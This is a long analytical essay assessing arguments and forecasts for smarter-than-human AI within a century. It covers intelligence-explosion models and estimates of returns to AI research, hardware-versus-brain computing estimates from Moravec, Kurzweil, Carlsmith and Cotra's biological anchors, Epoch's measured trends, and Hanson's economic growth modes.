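Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a shortage of resources, a lack of interest, deliberate prevention, or a disaster like nuclear war. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle: people may decide not to build AI+, or the AI+ may decide not to build a successor. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

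The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) suggests that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity, and he considers this the most serious problem with the argument.

Chalmers's argument makes an exception for defeaters, but the claim that smarter-than-human machines will arrive within a century does not. Anyone who uses his argument to support the claim must therefore also estimate the chance that no defeater occurs. A bigger problem is that he allows centuries for human-level AI and further decades for AI+, so the claim could be false even if all his premises are true.

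Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These are personal judgements about how fast research will go, and none of his numbered premises supports them.

### How much improvement does research buy?

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large a return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

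He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one further neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to less than one. This average, called k, was 1.0006 in Fermi's reactor, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So both the size of the return and the time it takes to arrive matter.

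In a simple model of AI progress, r measures the returns to research: it is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much useful AI work a given amount of hardware can do. It is proportional to (cumulative effort)^r.

Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research. After efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

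If we assume that the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96 | about 17,900 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,020 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17 | about 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | about 6 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | about 3.3 years |
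| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 | about 2.5 years |

At r = 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 41 months for r = 2 and about nine years for r = 1.2. This is a mathematical singularity. Physical limits would stop any real system from reaching it, so the model is only informative about the period before those limits begin to matter.

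### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that cumulative effort doubles once, r is 2. In OpenAI's work on image recognition, one of their data sources, the computing power needed to run a recognition program at a given standard fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

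They measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which may be misleading because those researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, crediting it all to the researchers overestimates r for a future in which the hardware stays fixed.

Other estimates vary widely. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports that Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, found values between 0.8 and 3.5 across several areas of software. It also reports a central estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Tom Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers the whole table above, from a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years to one that takes longer than all of recorded history. Davidson and colleagues put the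 chance that software research alone would keep accelerating at about 50%, which seems fair given such weak evidence.

The essay explaining their odds gives only qualitative reasons, and Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* relies on mathematical work that had not yet been published.

Even if progress accelerates, it may not go very far. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion has a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers. Davidson is an author of all these Forethought estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

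### Explosions in software, chips and factories

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the work AI takes over.

| Kind | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training methods and data | About three months to train a leading system | About 50% |
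| AI-technology | Also designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make a new stock of chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Also builds the chips, with robots that mine materials and run factories | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% |

These odds apply only if AI has already automated all the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. For the software estimate, that work is the research at AI companies, and AI systems already do some of it, but not all.

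The high figure for a full-stack explosion rests on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so doubling the inputs at least doubles the output. If the robots also improve their own design, the output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could keep output from growing this fast, but Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

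The slower kinds of explosion are therefore more likely. That matters a lot for predicting the next five years, but much less for a claim about the next century, because a century would leave time for many rounds of improvement even if each factory added years of delay.

The paper also estimates how far each kind of progress could go before reaching physical limits. Better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10¹³, better chips by a further 10⁶, and more chips by another 10⁵. If recent trends hold, every thousandfold increase brings a jump in ability like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone would provide about four such jumps. Nobody knows whether four jumps would take a human-level system far beyond human ability, since nobody has seen even one jump from human level.

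### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not justified. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He adds that using machines as researchers would not help, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

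The figures for chips are less damaging than they look. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled between 21 and 22 times. An eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four doublings. That makes about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, the same figure that Davidson and colleagues give for computing power per dollar. In the model, a value of 5 would produce a very rapid explosion if machines supplied the effort. Ideas can become harder to find and progress can still accelerate, provided that the number of researchers grows fast enough. (The true value for machine researchers would be lower than 5, because chip research also needs equipment and capital.)

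Thorstad has a better point about how long high returns last. The model treats r as constant, but r may well fall as the best ideas run out. He mentions a model from 1960 in which the world's population grew ever faster and became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected a peak of around 11 billion. We can't know from measurements of r over the past decade what it will be after efficiency has grown a millionfold.

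He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

How serious this problem is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. When a rating rises steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially. Chalmers accepted that his argument would fail on some measures of intelligence and succeed on others, and said that only measures close to our ordinary idea of intelligence are of interest. Thorstad's objection is strong against the idea of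 a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a human, which may have no definite meaning. It is weaker against Davidson and colleagues, who already convert a ten-trillionfold gain in software into only four jumps in ability.

### Computing power and experiments

An AI that does research needs computers to run experiments as well as to think. If the amount of hardware is fixed, adding more AI researchers leaves each with less for experiments. Thorstad points out that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the process can never run more than ten times as fast, even if everything else happens instantly.

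With r = 2, this might matter after the fifth doubling. Each later doubling takes less than three months, which is about how long it takes to train a leading system today, so the model is wrong from then on unless training also gets faster.

Eth and Davidson reply that it could. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so the same hardware could run more of them in less time. They expect these limits to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion. Their argument is plausible for small experiments, but less convincing if the most useful discoveries show up only in very large systems, since small tests would miss them.

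### Is intelligence something that can explode?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, and that no brain is good at solving problems in general. If an AI improved only its own "brain", he argued, its body, environment and culture would soon hold it back. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional power over the world.

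Thorstad notes that Chollet, who did not reject the idea of measuring intelligence, later defined it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced.

Chalmers had already offered a version of his argument that does not mention general intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps create systems with more of it. Programming is the obvious candidate, because a better programmer can write a better programming system. Other abilities would also improve if they are linked to programming or if the improved programming systems can build systems that have them.

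This answers the objection that general intelligence doesn't exist, but Chollet's point about situations still applies. Programming might improve enormously while biology and politics improve much less, for the reasons Kelly and Amodei gave. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and admits that nobody knows how closely the abilities are linked. The objection seems weaker against a full-stack explosion, in which the machines change their surroundings as well as their software.

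### Hanson against a sudden local takeoff

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's view as he understood it, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and invest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Replacing brains with silicon gives no reason to expect a different kind of growth. Any one AI would be tiny next to an economy of more than seven billion people, so it would gain far more from the world's research than from its efforts to improve itself. AIs would spread through the economy and growth would speed up gradually, giving people some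 chance to react.

Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a bad guide because farmers, scientists and programmers could reinvest their gains in tools and knowledge but could not upgrade their own brains. He argued that an AI could rewrite its software or buy more hardware without waiting for new chip factories. He compared this with a nuclear reactor that does not depend on delayed neutrons, in which the chain reaction can grow much faster.

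Whether Yudkowsky or Hanson is right depends partly on where improvements come from. If better software is enough, one company could keep its discoveries to itself and pull ahead, as Yudkowsky feared. If progress also needs better chips, that company would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which Davidson and colleagues expect to share in the resulting power. That would be much closer to Hanson's picture. The odds that software alone is enough are about even, so the estimates of r don't settle the dispute.

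Yudkowsky quotes Hanson as expecting the world economy to double in between a month and a year once machines can do human work. Even doubling in a year means 100% annual growth, more than three times the usual threshold for explosive growth.

### The century claim without an explosion

Chalmers calls a machine that outperforms the best humans AI+, and it comes before the amplification premise in his argument. The arrival of smarter-than-human machines therefore doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis or on a high value of r. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list human-level AI before 2100 and an intelligence explosion afterwards as separate claims. Thorstad also separates the two, granting for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence and objecting only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

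The model can be used to estimate what a century without an explosion might look like. With r = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, efficiency grows linearly and is about a hundred times higher after 100 years. By Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb, this gain is about two-thirds of the jump from one GPT model to the next, not counting better or additional hardware. It might take a machine from the level of a good scientist to slightly above the best, but it gives little reason to expect a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's.

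Rapid self-improvement matters more to the claim if human-level AI comes late. If human-level AI arrived in 2040, slow improvement would have nearly seventy years to produce something smarter before the deadline of 2109. If it arrived in 2100, only nine years would remain, and the claim would probably need rapid self-improvement to come true.

Slower growth would also weaken the case for acting now. Thorstad argues that if powerful AI is far off, safety methods designed for today's systems may be useless for later ones, and future generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. That argument depends on our recognising in time that we need to act, which nobody can promise when r could be anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6.

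## Dating the event from computer hardware and the brain

Most of the popular dates for smarter-than-human machines come from one calculation. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs, extends the trend in the price of computing, and finds the year when that much computing becomes cheap. This method is attractive because price data for computing go back more than a century, while there are no comparable data on progress towards intelligence. But the forecaster also has to decide what counts as cheap, and needs some reason to expect intelligent software at about the same time as the hardware.

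### How many operations per second does a brain perform?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, produced the best-known early estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. His reasoning went as follows:

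1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

The last step assumes that computing power is proportional to volume. Moravec also estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. If he had scaled by neurons instead, he would have got 10¹², a hundred times less.

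Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue chose its moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and played about as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so an estimate ten times higher or lower could have passed the same test.

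His figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He instead assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people might be able to find such shortcuts only after they had built a whole artificial brain. He therefore also considered simulating every neuron, which he estimated would take 10¹⁷ operations per second, the figure Anissimov used in GOOD.

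In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. But 200 per second is close to the peak firing rate, and using the average of about one would lower his estimate to about 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

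Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). They included counting signals between neurons, comparing parts of the brain with programs that do similar work, and using physical limits on energy. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. Counting signals alone gave him a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, a ten-thousandfold uncertainty.

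### A worked example

By Anissimov and Mijic's figures, a $10,000 machine performs 933 billion operations per second and the brain performs 10¹⁷, a gap of 16.7 doublings. Counting from the start of 2010, a $10,000 machine would match the brain in about 2035 if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, and in about 2043 if it doubles every two years. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the gap is about ten doublings, and a machine doubling every 18 months would close it in about 2025.

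The table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

| Time for computing per dollar to double | Brain at 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁷ (Anissimov and Mijic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2020 | 2025 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 24 months | 2023 | 2030 | 2039 | 2043 |
| 30 months | 2027 | 2035 | 2046 | 2052 |

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift the date by relatively few years. This is true if prices fall quickly. A tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which take just over three years at his rate of one doubling a year but more than eight years at one doubling every 30 months. Every date in the table still falls well before 2109, so the uncertainty weakens a forecast of a particular decade much more than it weakens the claim about a century.

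The date depends just as much on the price chosen for the hardware. Moravec and Kurzweil both based their dates on hardware costing $1,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that price arrives five years later than $10,000. Moravec thought in 1998 that supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But he also noted that a trained program can be copied, and he expected big computers at the factory to do the training once for a large number of cheap robots. In that case a developer might well pay for a supercomputer, because the cost would be spread across all the copies.

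Moravec put the date in the 2020s. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He knew that engineers were again predicting an end to this progress, but they had made similar predictions in the mid-1970s, and progress had then sped up.

Vinge took his view of the hardware largely from Moravec. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 is nearly the same. He added that a minority thought single neurons might compute so much that existing hardware fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, in which case we might never see a Singularity. But if computing power kept doubling every 18 months,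 it would grow by that factor in about 33 doublings, or fifty years, and match the brain's raw power in the 2040s.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil went beyond Moravec's extension of a price trend and claimed to explain why the trend exists and should continue. According to his "law of accelerating returns", an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next, so it keeps speeding up. He argued that success also attracts more money, which raises the rate of growth.

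Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The growth continued across five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and chips built in three dimensions to continue the growth.

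The model behind this has two equations. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge about how to build computers, W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. So W grows in proportion to itself, which makes it exponential. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate rises too, and the result is a "double exponential". (The formula Kurzweil prints for this case in fact simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which accelerates less. The curve he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.)

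The model assumes that a unit of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as it did at the start. This contradicts Thorstad's comparison of research with fishing. The model also treats computers as the only source of new knowledge about computers, though human engineers did most of the thinking in the twentieth century.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, with effective software by the mid-2020s. He nevertheless put the Singularity itself much later. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning from his book:

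1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will provide at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will be a billion times more powerful than all human brains.
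5. An expansion of that size would be a profound and disruptive transformation, which is the Singularity.

AI Impacts objects that there is no explanation for setting the threshold at a billion. Machines equal to the whole of humanity would already be arriving every year in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that wouldn't be disruptive enough. The billion might serve as an upper bound on when something dramatic should happen, but that is different from forecasting that it will happen then.

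The calculation also depends heavily on double-exponential growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows roughly 14 years for them, so the doubling time would have to fall to between five and six months. With one doubling a year, the same increase would take until the early 2060s.

### Milestones and S-curves

Besides using data on computers, Kurzweil plotted events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with how long ago each occurred on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which he read as continual acceleration. Critics suspect that the choice of events produced the line.

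This suspicion is reasonable, because events spread evenly on a logarithmic scale produce such a line. Suppose a list has one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on. The gap between each event and the next is always 90% of the earlier event's age, so the points form a straight line. A historian who knows more about recent times, and so lists more events from them, would draw nearly the same chart even if the pace of change had been constant.

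Kurzweil denied that his selection of events matters. He combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but not a bias towards recent events that all the authors share.

Two of the fifteen lists bear the name of Theodore Modis, a physicist whose work on milestones Kurzweil used and who became one of his sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalled that he had studied the subject years earlier and had avoided the movement around it because it sounded unscientific to him. He called Kurzweil's book one of the most serious on the subject, but accused Kurzweil of neglecting natural laws, precise definitions, data checking and estimates of uncertainty.

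Modis's more fundamental objection, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. The two are almost indistinguishable at first. A standard S-curve is only 10% below the matching exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. If the difference is first noticed at that point, only about tenfold growth remains, far less than the billionfold growth Kurzweil needed.

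Kurzweil agrees that each technology's growth levels off, but argues that growth continues across the series because a new S-curve has always begun before the old one ended. Four such transitions in one industry are decent evidence that another is possible, but they don't guarantee that it will happen, or that it will happen without a delay. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Kurzweil sees exponential growth everywhere he looks. Aaronson allowed that people might build superintelligent AIs within a century, but thought it less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

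### From hardware to intelligence

Even a perfect price forecast would predict only when the hardware will be available. Kurzweil called powerful enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Vinge expected the software to take many false starts and much experimentation, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers became substantially more powerful than brains. Anissimov wrote in GOOD that most AI researchers regard software as the main challenge.

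The case for linking hardware and software is that better hardware has repeatedly made better software possible. Moravec observed that a computer running a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. Once computers were fast enough, programs that learned from examples replaced programs with hand-made rules for reading printed text. He predicted that learning would matter more as computers became more powerful, and the later success of neural networks has proved him right.

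When the journal that published Moravec's paper invited comments, Robin Hanson asked what drove the progress. The exchange is on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If the cause is the speed of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson wrote, the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest. Almost nobody would expect that to work, so the number of researchers and their ideas must also matter, and a chart of hardware prices leaves out both.

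In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the fullest case that software would be late. They argued that Kurzweil's timeline requires our understanding of the brain to accelerate massively, but they expected progress to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that deeper study of a natural system demands increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job.

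They considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Duplicating the brain fails without understanding it, because a scan shows the parts but not how they behave. They also thought AI research was far from building a mind from scratch and was not improving exponentially.

Kurzweil replies that the genome specifies the brain in about 25 million bytes after compression, so the brain's design must be much simpler than it looks, with the same patterns repeated many times. The science writer Matt Ridley found this persuasive. The genome's size does limit how much design it can contain. But a short description can be very hard to understand. The genome works only through the chemistry of a growing body, and an adult brain also contains what it has learned. Biologists have had the human genome for more than twenty years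 and still can't work out from it how a brain functions.

Neither side established how long the remaining work would take. Kurzweil claimed that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, but AI Impacts notes that he never showed how many years this would take to produce working software. Its review of the opposing essay makes a similar complaint, that slow progress and a large amount of remaining work don't show whether the work will be finished by 2045.

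Both sides also expected brain science to matter more to AI than it has since. Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and their designers needed little new knowledge of the brain. This weakens the case that the complexity brake will hold back AI. It also means that Kurzweil's argument from brain scanning explains little of the progress that followed, even where he got the trends right.

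### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, developed the method much further in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the industrial revolution. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when people could afford to run a brain-sized program, but Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train one, because training a modern neural network takes vastly more computing than running it for a second.

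Nobody knows how much training such a system needs, so she used six "anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate the answer, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What determines the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while a child grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, which learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
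| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The lifetime anchor starts by multiplying 10¹⁵ operations per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds in the first 32 years of life. Cotra then adjusted the result, 10²⁴ operations, upwards because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations. The horizon matters because a system that finds out only after a year whether it did well needs far more experience, and therefore more computing, than one that finds out after every word.

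She then estimated when a developer could pay for each amount of computing. She assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest national economy. Together, these estimates gave a median date of around 2050 and roughly an 80% chance by 2100.

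In 2022, Cotra revised her personal forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her median moved to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She now thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and that AI able to automate research would be transformative even if it lacked some human abilities. The ten-year shift in two years came mostly from changes in her judgement, which suggests that the elaborate calculation had constrained the date less than it seemed to.

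The most basic criticism is that the anchors may be irrelevant. Evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, search for solutions in very different ways. We can't infer how much computing one needs from how much the other used, just as an engineer can't work out how much fuel an aircraft will burn from the energy a bird uses. The lifetime and evolution figures also differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, a gap that would take more than forty years to close at the growth rates Cotra assumed, so the result depends heavily on the weights she gave the anchors.

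The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that the weights put the date too late. He described several projects that he thought would very probably produce transformative AI if researchers had a trillion times the computing used for the largest systems of 2020. If he was right, the most demanding anchors deserved much less weight.

Critics who disagree with an input to Cotra's framework can at least change that input and recalculate. The framework also shows which inputs people can check over time.

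### What the measured trends show

Epoch has measured three of these inputs. The results differ from what the older forecasters expected, and in different directions.

Computing has become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Epoch estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises by about 30% a year at a fixed level of numerical precision, doubling about every 2.6 years. At that rate, the GOOD example's $10,000 machine would not match a brain that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second until about 2054. Kurzweil's formula gave 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 5 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second for each $1,000, roughly 400 times fewer. Part of this gap exists because Kurzweil counted a simpler kind of calculation that he thought could be a hundred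 times cheaper, and because AI chips run much faster when they use less precise numbers.

The computing used for training has grown far faster than the price trend alone would allow. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch found in 2024 that training computing for leading models had risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or 500 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Spread over 100 days, that would be nearly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, hundreds of times the highest brain estimate in the table of dates above. Developers bought a great deal of brain-sized hardware at once, whereas Moravec had expected them to wait until one brain's worth cost $1,000.

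Algorithms have also improved faster than Cotra assumed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The plausible range was five to 14 months, all of it shorter than Cotra's two to three years. The argument between Kurzweil and Allen lacked this kind of measurement, which counts against the view that AI software does not improve exponentially. However, it covers only the computing needed to predict text at a given level of performance, so it can't show how far that level is from human-level AI.

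On Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, price, spending and algorithms together multiply effective training power by about 2.5 a year, so a millionfold increase takes about 15 years. At the rates Epoch measured, they multiply it by 11 to 14 a year, and the same increase takes five to six years. Her original median now looks too late, unless the training power required is near the top of her range.

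Growth this fast can't go on for long, because it depends heavily on rising spending. Epoch found that the cost of the largest training runs rose about 2.4-fold a year. After nine years at that rate, a run that cost $500 million would cost more than a trillion dollars. In 2024, Epoch's researchers judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 400 times the figure for Grok 4, would be feasible by 2030, and that electricity was the most likely constraint. After that, progress would depend more on cheaper chips and better algorithms. The chance that training runs reach the necessary size in a given year is therefore unusually high while spending is still climbing, and lower afterwards. If the requirement is close to the evolution anchor, spending will reach its limit long before training runs are large enough, and the wait could last for much of the century.

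## Economic growth, past and modelled

Economists usually study how smarter machines would affect the world by looking at world output, the total value of the goods and services people produce in a year. At 3% annual growth, roughly the recent rate, output doubles in 23 years. At 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, it would double in 2.6 years. A century of 3% growth multiplies output by about 19, while a century at 30% would multiply it by about 250 billion, so any period of explosive growth would have to be fairly short.

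The historical argument for taking such rates seriously is that growth has sped up greatly before. For most of the last seven thousand years, output took about 900 years to double. An economist in the year 1000 who extended that trend would have thought today's growth rate absurd. Another large jump would therefore continue an old pattern, though we can't infer from the pattern what would cause it.

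### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, had already put numbers to this argument. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) divides economic history into "growth modes", periods in which output doubles at a steady rate until a faster mode takes over. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, going back two million years. For nearly all of that time people lived close to subsistence, so the economic historian Brad De Long could estimate output from population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence.

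Three modes fit these data with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | about 140-fold |

The modelled doubling time for industry is shorter than the 15 years that output actually took to double, because in the model the industrial revolution is a slow transition that was still under way in 2000. If the next mode brings a similar speed-up, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

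Hanson estimated when this might happen by counting doublings. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976, and if it had lasted for as many as hunting, in 1996. Animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry lasts for that many doublings, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

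The forecast of two-week doublings depends on how many growth modes the model has. Hanson also fitted a model with four modes, which had almost the same error (1.8%). In that model the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years, and an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. He preferred the three-mode model, but it did worse when he tested both using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, while the four-mode model predicted 35-fold and the actual growth was 37-fold. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, and two past transitions can't support a much stronger claim.

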